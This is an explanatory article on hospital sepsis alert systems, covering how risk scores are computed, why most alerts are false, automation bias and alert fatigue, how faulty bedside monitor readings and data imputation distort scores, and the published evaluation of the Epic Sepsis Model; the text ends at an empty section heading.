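# Sepsis Alerts and Faulty Bedside Monitors: Automation Bias, False Alarms and Safeguards

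## Sepsis, risk scores, bedside monitors and automation bias

A sepsis alert is a notice from hospital software that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The software calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record, and notifies staff when the score is high enough. Hospitals install these systems because clinicians often recognise sepsis late. However, many of the alerts are false, and one cause is a loose electrode or badly placed cuff that gives the software a wrong reading. Checking the patient first takes a few minutes, but staff who trust a false alert without checking may give antibiotics and two litres of fluid to a patient who doesn't need them.

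### What sepsis is and why it is hard to recognise

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for adults, defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. A patient with pneumonia, for example, has sepsis only once organs such as the kidneys or the brain begin to fail because of it. In septic shock the circulation also fails, and the risk of death is higher. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (Gray, Chung and colleagues) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. The guideline cites older estimates of 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The pandemic accounts for part of the gap, and differences in method probably account for much of the rest.

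No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. *Sepsis Definitions* quotes the 2016 consensus definition, which acknowledged that there were "no simple and unambiguous clinical criteria" to identify a septic patient. Fever and a fast heart rate accompany many other illnesses. Blood cultures, which look for bacteria in the bloodstream, are positive in only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis, so a negative culture does not rule it out. Prescott and colleagues therefore grade the diagnosis as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. "Possible" means that another illness is also a likely explanation.

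Alert systems should be judged against the baseline of experienced doctors, who often misdiagnose sepsis even without software to mislead them. *Sepsis mimics among presumed sepsis patients at intensive care admission* covers 2,664 intensive care patients who met the working criteria for sepsis. A quarter of them had negative cultures and, on review, no probable infection; most of these had heart or lung conditions. The share of patients without a probable infection is higher in emergency departments. According to *Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Immunocompromised Patients Treated With IV Antibiotics*, bacterial infection was definite or probable in only about half of the immunocompromised patients who received intravenous antibiotics for possible sepsis, and in nearly 60% of the others.

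### The harm of waiting and the harm of treating

The case for giving antimicrobial drugs quickly is strongest in shock. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* call for them ideally within one hour of recognition for septic shock, even if only possible, and for probable or definite sepsis without shock. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, with treatment within three hours if the concern persists. When infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, they suggest withholding the drugs and watching the patient closely.

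SCCM rates the certainty of the evidence behind all of these limits as very low. Prescott and colleagues pooled dozens of observational studies and found fewer early deaths among patients who received antibiotics sooner, but the margins of error included no difference. Two randomised trials found no benefit, though most of their patients were not in shock and the treatment times in the compared groups differed by well under three hours. The guideline's evidence is not precise enough to support the widely circulated figure that each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%, which CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeats.

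Needless antibiotics also breed resistant bacteria, disturb the body's normal microbes and cause side effects. Fluid is the other standard treatment. For patients whose sepsis has left their organs short of blood flow, SCCM suggests at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person. Prescott and colleagues note that harm from fluid generally appears at much larger volumes, above about 50 millilitres per kilogram. That is less reassuring for patients whose hearts are failing, who may tolerate the fluid least and are perhaps the most likely to be mistaken for septic. Among emergency patients with normal immunity who turned out not to have a bacterial infection, the most common alternative diagnosis was heart disease or an excess of fluid already in the body.

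### From the sensor to the treatment

A sepsis alert starts with sensors on the patient (adhesive electrodes, a finger clip, an inflatable cuff) that pick up physical signals. The bedside monitor turns these signals into numbers such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The numbers go into the electronic record, some automatically and some after a nurse enters or confirms them. The record also holds laboratory results, age and past diagnoses. A model then uses this data to compute a sepsis risk score, which estimates the patient's chance of having sepsis now or developing it within hours. When the score reaches the alert threshold, which the hospital or vendor has chosen, the system notifies staff.

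The response to an alert depends on the hospital's protocol. Prescott and colleagues describe one common form, the "code sepsis", in which a clinician or an automated algorithm triggers the call and a team comes to the bedside to assess the patient and begin treatment. Some protocols carry deadlines. SEP-1, a US government quality measure, requires broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria, within three hours of the onset of sepsis, so whoever answers the alert has limited time to act. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis*, which covers 241 US hospitals, reports that only 9.5% of the suspected cases treated with such drugs had resistant organisms.

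An artefact is a recorded value caused by the sensor, its placement or movement rather than by the patient's physiology. It can enter at the first link, and each later link will use it unless somebody has built in a check. Artefacts are also harder to spot from a distance. A nurse at the bedside can see a jagged trace on the monitor and a wire hanging loose, but a doctor who reads the alert on a phone two floors away may see only a score.

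Staff also have to tell a sepsis alert from a monitor alarm, since both interrupt them and may concern the same patient. A monitor alarm sounds when one vital sign crosses a set limit, such as a heart rate above 130 beats a minute, and the screen shows the cause. A sepsis alert comes from a model that combines many inputs, and it can appear when all of them are within their alarm limits. The alert may therefore be correct even if no monitor alarm has sounded, and whoever answers it has to find out which inputs raised the score before checking them.

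### Rules, learned models and what they estimate

Nurses can apply the oldest sepsis criteria by hand. Under SIRS, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, a patient screens positive with two or more of four signs, which *Immune Deregulation in Sepsis and Septic Shock* lists as fast breathing, a fast heart rate, an abnormal temperature and an abnormal white blood cell count. A healthy person who has just exercised can meet the first two. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* report that the early definition of sepsis built on SIRS caught most cases but was poor at identifying which patients would go on to organ failure or death. Early warning scores such as NEWS2 add up points for each abnormal vital sign. SCCM recommends these scores or SIRS for screening in hospital over qSOFA, a shorter rule that misses too many patients.

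In a learned model, an algorithm derives the rule from the records of past patients by finding the combination of inputs that best separates those who had sepsis from those who did not. Examples include the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large vendor of electronic records, and TREWS, a Johns Hopkins University system that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2026. Such models can use far more of the record than a hand-written rule can, but their output is harder to trace. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, point out that rule-based systems behave predictably, while a learned model may go on producing confident predictions from data unlike anything in its training. A nurse who doubts the heart rate can leave it out of the SIRS criteria and count again, but cannot do the same with a learned model unless its designers have provided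 a way. Prescott and colleagues make no recommendation on artificial intelligence for screening and leave the matter to future comparative studies.

Detection models estimate whether a patient has sepsis now, and prediction models estimate whether the patient will develop it within hours. If a detection model flags a patient who looks well, the clinician has some reason to doubt the alert. The same examination is weaker evidence against a prediction model's alert, because the patient would be expected to look well now whether or not the prediction is correct.

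Both kinds estimate risk without recommending a drug or dose. Challen and colleagues describe a separate line of research in which algorithms learn treatment strategies, such as how to dose the blood thinner heparin or which blood glucose level to aim for in septic patients. A wrong input to a dosing model can change the treatment itself, while a wrong input to a sepsis risk score affects treatment only through someone's decision, unless the hospital has linked the alert directly to an order.

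### Three measures of an alert

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, which leads to serious mistakes. The table shows 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

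| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 80%, and correctly leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, a specificity of 90%. Only 40 of the 135 patients it flags have sepsis, so the positive predictive value is about 30%, and about seven in ten alerts are false. This happens without any malfunction, because patients without sepsis so greatly outnumber those with it that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones.

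Real figures can be much worse. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of screening scores on 221,429 ambulance records. NEWS2 did best, with a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6%, but its positive predictive value was 6.5%, meaning that only about one in fifteen flagged patients had sepsis. They also say that no available screening tool has both high sensitivity and high specificity.

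### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and neglect evidence against it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts an older definition, in which the system's cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. For example, a nurse starts the sepsis protocol after an alert shows a heart rate of 150, even though the pulse at the wrist is 80. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a patient is newly confused and has mottled skin, but nobody calls the doctor because there is no alert.

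Automation bias means using an alert's output as a substitute for examining the patient, so not every needless treatment after an alert is an example of it. A doctor who examines the patient, weighs the findings and still mistakes heart failure for sepsis has made an ordinary diagnostic error. Looking at the right data doesn't always prevent the bias. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it.

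The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and listed training among the factors that may reduce it. Both findings can be true if training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Goddard and colleagues also name workload, task complexity and time pressure as influences, all of which are present on a busy ward at night. However, much of this research comes from aviation and process control. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, judges that the evidence of harm to clinicians' diagnoses still rests on single studies or weak designs, which cannot show how large or lasting the effect is.

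Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts that forms when most of them are false or add nothing, looks like the opposite of automation bias. *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing editorial (Limongi, 2026), describes both problems through two illustrative scenes, not data. In one, a nurse receives the third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable on examination and, after weeks of false alarms, dismisses it by reflex. In the other, a less experienced colleague delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system "did not flag anything".

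Both can happen on one ward because staff can respond differently to an alert and to its absence. Researchers who study alarms distinguish these responses, which Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call compliance and reliance in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert comes, and reliance is the tendency to hold off as long as none does. The invented ward in the table gives staff good reason for low compliance and high reliance. Seven in ten of its alerts are false, while 855 of the 865 unflagged patients, nearly 99%, do not have sepsis. Staff who learn to doubt the alerts and trust the silence are right on average, but this puts the ten unflagged patients who do have sepsis at risk.

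The two responses are not fully independent. In some laboratory experiments, false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance. If the same happens on wards, staff who receive many false alerts would also watch unflagged patients more closely, but it is unclear how far this applies to nurses with a dozen patients each. Fatigue also does not rule out commission errors. Alerts reach different people at different hours, and staff are probably less likely to dismiss an alert showing a heart rate of 150 than one with a borderline score, even if the 150 came from a loose electrode.

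Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that trust in a system's silence needs its own term, "AI Omission Trust", because there is no advice on the screen for anyone to question. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it, and most other authors count the resulting mistakes as omission errors. Whichever term is used, they are right that making clinicians justify accepting an alert does not help a patient who never triggered one.

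Changing the alert threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose the invented hospital raises it, and the system now flags 30 patients with sepsis and 19 without. Most alerts are now true, which should reduce alert fatigue. But the system misses 20 patients with sepsis instead of 10, and staff have more reason than before to believe it.

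## How a faulty reading becomes a high sepsis score

In the invented hospital, seven in ten alerts were false even though every reading was correct. Faulty readings add more false alerts and also hide some real sepsis cases, because a fault can push a reading up or down. Most sepsis scores rise when heart rate or breathing rate goes up and when blood pressure or oxygen saturation goes down. Many also count both a fever and an unusually low temperature as warning signs.

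| Sensor | Fault | Reading | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG electrodes | Monitor counts noise or T waves as beats | Heart rate too high | Up |
| ECG electrodes | Monitor misses small heartbeats | Heart rate too low | Down |
| Chest impedance | Monitor counts movement as breaths | Breathing rate too high | Up |
| Chest impedance | Monitor misses shallow breaths | Breathing rate too low | Down, unless the score also counts slow breathing |
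| Pressure cuff | Cuff too large, or arm above the heart | Pressure too low | Up |
| Pressure cuff | Cuff too small, or arm below the heart | Pressure too high | Down |
| Arterial line | Air bubble, kink or clot, or transducer too high | Pressure too low | Up |
| Arterial line | Tubing resonates, or transducer too low | Pressure too high | Down |
| Pulse oximeter | Movement, stray light or a badly placed clip | Often too low | Up |
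| Temperature probe | Probe loses contact or sits far from the body's core | Too low | Down if it hides a fever, up if the score counts low temperatures |

### Heart rate and breathing rate

A bedside monitor gets the heart rate from the electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal, which it picks up through adhesive electrodes on the chest. Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike, the QRS complex, followed by a lower, rounder bump, the T wave. The monitor should count only the spikes. *T Wave Oversensing* (Francis, 2010) explains that when a patient's T waves are tall and sharp, the monitor beeps twice for every heartbeat, the displayed rate climbs and the alarm for a fast heart rate sounds. Counting every beat twice turns a rate of 88 into 176. A loose electrode or a moving patient can have a similar effect by adding electrical noise that resembles heartbeats.

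The monitor can make the opposite error, missing heartbeats, when the spikes are too small. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every waveform and alarm from 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8% false. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. This patient's spikes were small in most of the ECG leads (the different electrical views of the heart), so the monitor missed beats and reported pauses and slow rhythms that had not happened. The displayed heart rate is probably wrong much less often than these rhythm alarms. But a patient with sepsis and small spikes could have a racing heart while the monitor shows a normal rate.

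The breathing rate usually comes from the same electrodes. The monitor sends a very small alternating current through the chest and measures the impedance, or resistance to that current, which rises as the lungs fill and falls as they empty. Software counts the rises. *A review of the literature on the accuracy, strengths, and limitations* of three ways to measure breathing (Bawua, Miaskowski and colleagues, 2021) lists poor skin contact, swapped or disconnected leads, and pulling or pressing on the electrodes as causes of error. It reproduces one recording in which movement alone set off an alarm for 55 breaths a minute. The reading can also be far too low. Drew and colleagues show a patient who was breathing adequately on a ventilator while the monitor displayed a rate of 4 breaths a minute.

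Impedance is not very accurate even when nothing is obviously wrong. Bawua and colleagues summarise a study by Lovett and colleagues of 159 emergency patients, in which the monitor's rate could differ from a careful one-minute count by almost ten breaths. The monitor detected only 40% of the patients who were breathing faster than 20 times a minute, and it wrongly showed a fast rate for about 14% of the others. The triage nurses did no better, at 38% and 16%. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in breathing rate, because the researchers counted after the nurses had finished.

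The ECG and breathing measurements share electrodes, so one disturbance can corrupt both. Drew and colleagues describe a monitor that reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. Six of the seven ECG leads appeared to show that rhythm, but the seventh lead, the arterial line and the pulse oximeter all showed a normal heartbeat. The investigators thought the patient was probably brushing their teeth. The same movement also corrupted the breathing signal, and the monitor displayed 162 breaths a minute. The bedside screen normally showed only two leads, and the clean one was not among them, so a nurse looking only at the ECG would have seen nothing to contradict the alarm.

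### Blood pressure

Most patients have their blood pressure taken with an inflatable cuff, and its fit affects the reading of systolic pressure, the peak at each heartbeat. *Attention to blood pressure cuff sizes is important* cites a randomised trial in which a cuff one size too small read 4.8 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) too high, and a cuff one size too large read 3.6 mmHg too low. Arm position can matter more. *A Survey on Blood Pressure Measurement Technologies* includes results from 69 people whose average systolic pressure was 133 mmHg with the arm at heart level and 143 mmHg with it on a chair's armrest. Propping the arm above the heart lowers the reading, and lower readings raise a sepsis score. Movement, vibration and uneven inflation also cause errors, according to *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* (Bergmann, Vakitbilir and colleagues, 2025).

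Sicker patients may have an arterial line, a thin catheter in an artery that connects through fluid-filled tubing to a pressure sensor. In overdamping, an air bubble, a kink or a partial clot absorbs some of each pulse, so the systolic pressure reads too low. In underdamping, the tubing resonates and exaggerates the peak, so the systolic pressure reads too high. *Towards the automatic detection and correction of abnormal arterial pressure waveforms* (Michard, 2024) reports underdamping in up to a third of critically ill patients. Underdamping can conceal a falling pressure and tends to lower a sepsis score. Damping barely affects the mean pressure, so a score that uses the mean is less vulnerable to these faults than one that uses the systolic value.

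Using the mean does not help if the transducer is at the wrong height. Saugel, Kouz and colleagues (2020) explain in *How to measure blood pressure using an arterial catheter* that the weight of the fluid in the tubing changes the reading by 7.5 mmHg for every 10 centimetres of height error. If the transducer hangs on a pole and someone lowers the bed by 30 centimetres, the transducer is then too high. Every pressure reads about 22 mmHg low until a nurse adjusts it, so a systolic pressure of 118 would appear as 96.

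Replacing the arterial line with a cuff introduces a different error. Saugel and colleagues note that cuffs tend to overestimate low pressures. A patient going into septic shock may therefore have a slightly higher reading on a cuff than on a line, which would lower the sepsis score.

### Oxygen saturation and temperature

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or earlobe. It estimates the blood's oxygen level from the part of the light absorption that changes with each pulse. That part is a small fraction of the light, so other changes can easily distort it. The device can recognise random movement fairly easily, but *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* warns that movement in time with the heartbeat is harder to recognise because the oximeter can mistake it for the pulse. The review also notes that dyes injected for scans or surgery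 can produce low readings in patients whose oxygen has not fallen.

*Optical crosstalk and other forms of light interference* adds badly placed sensors and outside light to the causes of false readings. In one operating theatre, infrared pulses from a surgical navigation system, emitted four times a second, made the displayed oxygen saturation drop suddenly. Few ward patients will be near such a system, but it is common for a clip to slip half off a finger. A false drop in saturation from 97% to 90% adds three points to a patient's NEWS2 score.

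Thermometers used away from the body's core mostly read low. *The diagnostic accuracy of digital, infrared and mercury-in-glass thermometers*, a review of 46 studies, found that they can underestimate core temperature by up to 1 °C, plus random error. When such a thermometer shows a fever, the fever is usually real, but a normal reading does not rule one out. In *Comparison of Wireless Continuous Axillary and Core Temperature Measurement after Major Surgery*, the reading from a continuous armpit probe moved well away from core temperature within a minute of the patient opening the armpit. The low reading would reduce a score that counts only fever. But SIRS also counts temperatures below 36 °C, so a patient who reaches for a glass of water could gain one of the two signs needed for a positive screen.

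### A loose electrode, worked through

An invented model with three inputs shows how much damage one sensor can do. It first computes the log-odds of sepsis:

log-odds = −4.0 + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.12 × (breathing rate − 16) + 0.04 × (120 − systolic pressure)

The odds are the chance of sepsis divided by the chance of no sepsis, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model converts the log-odds back into a probability by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

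The patient's true heart rate is 88, breathing rate 18 and systolic pressure 118. The three terms add 0.24, 0.24 and 0.08 to −4.0, which gives −3.44, or a risk of about 3%. Then an electrode works loose. The monitor counts noise as heartbeats and chest movements, and it displays a heart rate of 176 and a breathing rate of 38, although the patient's condition has not changed.

| Readings used | Log-odds | Risk of sepsis |
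|---|---|---|
| All three correct | −3.44 | 3% |
| Only heart rate wrong | −0.80 | 31% |
| Only breathing rate wrong | −1.04 | 26% |
| Heart rate and breathing rate wrong | 1.60 | 83% |

If the alert threshold is 50%, the two wrong values trigger an alert only together. The false heart rate multiplies the odds by 14 and the false breathing rate by a further 11, so the odds are about 154 times what they should be. The transducer that hung 30 centimetres too high would raise this patient's risk only from 3% to 7%.

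Multiplying the odds twice makes sense if each reading gives separate information about the patient. A fast heart rate might come from pain or fever, but serious illness is more likely if the patient is also breathing fast. Here one loose electrode produced both false numbers, so the second adds no independent evidence of illness. Fitting the model to past patients does not necessarily solve this. The fitted weights account for heart rate and breathing rate often rising together in sick people, but not for both rising because of a fault, unless the training data contained many such faults and the model had an input that revealed them.

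Clinicians can make the same mistake. A doctor who distrusts a single odd value may accept two because they seem to confirm each other. For the same reason, requiring two abnormal signs before an alert isn't enough to prevent false alarms. SIRS already requires two, and the loose electrode meets that requirement because heart rate (176) and breathing rate (38) are two of the four SIRS signs. These three readings would raise the NEWS2 score from 0 to 6, above the 5 at which many hospitals call for an urgent review.

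The example probably exaggerates the effect on some real systems. In this formula, risk keeps rising with heart rate, but many learned models use decision trees, which sort values into ranges and may treat 176 much like 140. Real models also have dozens of other inputs, and normal laboratory results may lower the score. The size of that reduction depends on the model, and a hospital can measure it by running a corrupted record through its own system.

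### How often alerts come from artefact

The best count by vital sign comes from a 24-bed step-down unit in Pittsburgh, for patients too ill for an ordinary ward but not ill enough for intensive care. In *Machine learning can classify vital sign alerts as real or artifact*, Hravnak, Chen and colleagues (2015) recorded 1,582 alerts over eight weeks of monitoring. They defined an alert as a reading outside wide limits for at least 80% of a five-minute window. Readings outside those limits included a breathing rate below 8 or above 36 and a saturation of 85% or less. A committee of four experts labelled 631 of the alerts as real, artefact or impossible to classify, and the researchers used the labels to train an artefact filter.

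| Vital sign | Real | Artefact | Share due to artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 45 | 40 | 47% |
| Oxygen saturation | 181 | 93 | 34% |
| Breathing rate | 132 | 25 | 16% |

Together that is 158 artefacts in 516 alerts, or about three in ten. The remaining 115 labelled alerts were presumably those the experts could not classify and a few for heart rate, which were too rare to analyse. The loose-electrode example involves both heart rate and breathing rate. The study has no artefact figure for heart rate, and breathing rate alerts had the lowest share of artefacts of the three types analysed.

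These percentages are shares of alerts, and most readings never cross a limit, so they don't mean that 47% of all blood pressures on the unit were false. The five-minute rule also removed brief disturbances, which are probably the most common kind. The remaining artefacts had lasted about four minutes or longer, so they had a good chance of reaching the patient's record.

Expert labels can also be wrong. *What is new in hemodynamic monitoring and management?* describes a study by Pasma and colleagues in which observers marked blood pressure artefacts as they happened during 88 operations. Another person later marked the same operations from the recordings and found only 32% of the artefacts that the observers had seen. Someone in the room can see the surgeon lean on the cuff, which appears in a recording only as a fall in pressure. If the Pittsburgh committee worked from recordings, it may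 have accepted some artefacts as real.

The proportion will also vary with the setting. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, alerts for saturation below 92% fell from a median of 16 per patient per day to none after the researchers removed artefacts and applied clinical criteria. That figure combines the two steps, so we cannot tell how many of the alerts came from faulty readings and how many from real dips that did not meet the criteria.

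### From the monitor into the record

A monitor usually averages its readings before it displays a number. Most conventional pulse oximeters average over eight seconds by default, according to *Oxygen in the neonatal ICU*, a review of oxygen treatment in newborns. Averaging over a longer period produces fewer false alarms but can hide a real drop in oxygen.

The type of average matters too. Suppose a monitor takes one heart rate reading a second, the true rate is 88, and noise produces readings of 176 for 20 seconds in a minute. The mean for that minute is 117, while the median, the middle value, is still 88. If the noise lasts 40 seconds, the mean is 147 and the median is 176. Borowski, Siebig and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems*, tested a more elaborate median-based filter, which also ignores outliers only until they fill more than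 half of its window. Such filters work well against brief noise from a cough or a turn in bed, but they let through false readings from an electrode that has been loose for ten minutes.

The monitor may have detected the problem. Drew and colleagues counted 538,277 messages reading "Artifact" over 31 days, about 11 for each hour of patient monitoring. The message appears as silent text, and the monitor continues to analyse the heart rhythm. To collect silent and technical messages like this one, the researchers needed a research version of the software that exports data from the monitoring network. An ordinary hospital connection may therefore deliver the heart rate of 176 without the warning. Anyone installing a sepsis system should ask the vendor whether signal-quality messages reach the model.

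The researchers also found that the patient numbers staff typed into the monitors were unreliable, so they had to match recordings to patients using the hospital's log of bed transfers. If a sepsis system relies on the typed number, an accurate heart rate can raise the wrong patient's score.

Automatic charting stores whatever the monitor displays at the moment of transfer. A nurse who has to confirm each value can reject the 176, fix the electrode and enter 88, but only if the nurse looks at the trace before confirming. Confirmation also takes time, so a real deterioration takes longer to affect the score.

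Values that staff measure by hand are not reliably better. Bawua and colleagues report that clinicians often estimate, guess or omit the breathing rate, and that some admit to copying the previous one. They cite a study of 62 patients in which the record held one breathing rate a day, compared with five blood pressures. A copied rate of 18 looks normal even if the patient is now breathing much faster, and it lowers the score of someone who may be developing sepsis.

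### Filling in missing values

Eventually the loose electrode falls off, or a nurse disconnects the patient for a scan, and the readings stop. Many models can't run with missing inputs, so the software fills them in, which is called imputation. The simplest method carries the last value forward. In the example, the last values were 176 and 38, and the risk stays at 83% until someone records new values. By then the fault is over, so whoever comes to check finds no noisy trace on the monitor.

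Filling the gap with average values, a heart rate of 85 and a breathing rate of 19, avoids this and returns the patient's estimated risk to 3%. But the same method would erase real signs of illness. For a patient with a true heart rate of 130, a breathing rate of 30 and a systolic pressure of 95, the model estimates a risk of 54%. If the electrodes come off and the software substitutes 85 and 19, the estimate falls to 8% although the patient is just as ill.

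Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, measured how much the way missing values are handled matters. They used records from 40,336 intensive care patients in two US hospital systems, in which 72% of the hourly values were missing, mostly laboratory results. They filled the gaps using nine different methods and, in a tenth version of the data, left them for the model to handle. They trained the same type of model with the same settings on each version, then tested it on 12,101 patients left out of training. Each model flagged the 10% of patients with the highest scores, or 1,211 people.

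The lists of flagged patients differed considerably. The researchers compared each pair of lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no patients in common. Carrying values forward scored 0.40 to 0.45 against every other method. In a 100-bed unit where each method flags ten patients, about four of the ten would be different people. The eight methods that fill gaps with averages or estimates agreed better with one another, at 0.50 to 0.75.

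The AUROC, the usual test of a model, would have missed most of this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight methods, 22 had no statistically significant difference in AUROC, yet the methods in those pairs still flagged different patients. This happens because most flagged patients do not have sepsis. If two patients without sepsis swap places in the ranking, one may no longer be flagged, but the AUROC stays the same. Changing the imputation method mostly replaces some false alerts with others, and a hospital that monitors only the AUROC after a software update would not notice.

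Carrying values forward had the highest AUROC of the ten methods, 0.816, and about 30% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the top of a 26% to 30% range. Siddappa and colleagues suggest that an old abnormal result is still informative because doctors order tests when they are worried. They also suggest, less favourably, that the method may keep using extreme values after they have stopped being true. The timing of the alerts gives this second explanation some support. When only the carry-forward version flagged a patient with sepsis, and did so before the recorded onset, the median warning was 5 hours, compared with 22 to 26 hours for patients whom both methods in a comparison flagged.

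The researchers did not test either explanation, and their records do not show which values came from faulty sensors. The study therefore shows that the filling method changes who gets an alert, but not how many alerts come from artefacts that the software carried forward. The researchers also deliberately left the age of each value out of the models to isolate the effect of imputation. A system that records when each heart rate was measured could give less weight to a reading from six hours ago.

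### Recalls and reported incidents

Manufacturing defects can cause faulty readings. In February 2026 Masimo, which makes monitoring equipment, began mailing recall notices for an ECG electrode assembly. According to the FDA, the assembly's ECG feature may detect an extremely slow or fast heart rate in patients whose heart rate is normal. The agency attributes the problem to the company's control of its manufacturing process. Unlike a loose electrode, a bad batch can affect many patients at once, and a replacement from the same box may not help. According to the recall entry, false alarms could distract staff from true ones and delay treatment. The entry does not mention sepsis scores, but a false heart rate could reach a score the same way it reaches an alarm.

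There appears to be no published case of a sepsis alert being traced to a faulty monitor. The link is inferred from separate findings: monitors produce false values, some of these last for minutes, one disturbance can corrupt two vital signs, and sepsis models use those vital signs. Each finding is well supported, but nobody has measured how often the whole sequence happens or how often a patient is treated because of it.

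The lack of reports is weak evidence that such cases are rare. False sepsis alerts are so common that staff have little reason to investigate any one of them, and an investigation would need the original waveform. The San Francisco researchers had to install extra software to save their waveforms. Without the waveform, the record may show only a heart rate of 176 at 2:10 and 88 at 3:00, as it would if the patient had really been ill and then recovered.

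## Working out how likely sepsis is after an alert

Staff who receive a sepsis alert usually can't tell at once whether a faulty reading caused it. But they can estimate how likely sepsis is if they know how common it is among similar patients and how accurate the system is. The best-documented system is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The original version was a weighted sum of entries in the patient's record, like the invented formula in the loose-electrode example but with many more inputs. It rescored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

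### From published counts to a probability

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
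|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 843 / 2,552, or 33%. Specificity was 29,775 / 35,903, or 83%. Positive predictive value was 843 / 6,971, or 12%. Before any alert, a patient's risk of sepsis was 6.6%. The risk was 12% for patients with an alert and 5.4% for those without one, so staff learned little from either result.

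A hospital with a different rate of sepsis can't simply copy the 12%. It needs the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity):

0.330 / 0.171 = 1.93

Multiplying the odds of sepsis before the alert by this ratio gives the odds after it. At Michigan the odds before the alert were 2,552 / 35,903, or 0.071. Multiplying them by 1.93 gives 0.137, which is a probability of 12%. The risk after the same alert would be about 4% if 2% of patients had sepsis, and about 33% if 20% did.

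The AUROC was 0.63. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* reported this as the model classifying 63% of patients correctly, a common misreading. At a threshold of 6, the model classified 80% correctly. A system that never sent an alert would have classified 93% correctly, because most patients do not have sepsis.

Many of the 843 true alerts were also for patients clinicians were already treating. Only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients the model flagged.

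### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration "hypothetical". It said the low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending physicians and nurses should have a higher one. It added the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. MedCity News also quotes Epic's objection that the study left out the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

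A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts, as Epic says, but the AUROC covers every possible threshold, so a value of 0.63 means that no threshold would have made the model accurate. The threshold was not especially unusual either. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and that Michigan's own hospital used 6.

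Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic trained the model on hospital billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, while the researchers used clinical criteria. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

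### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

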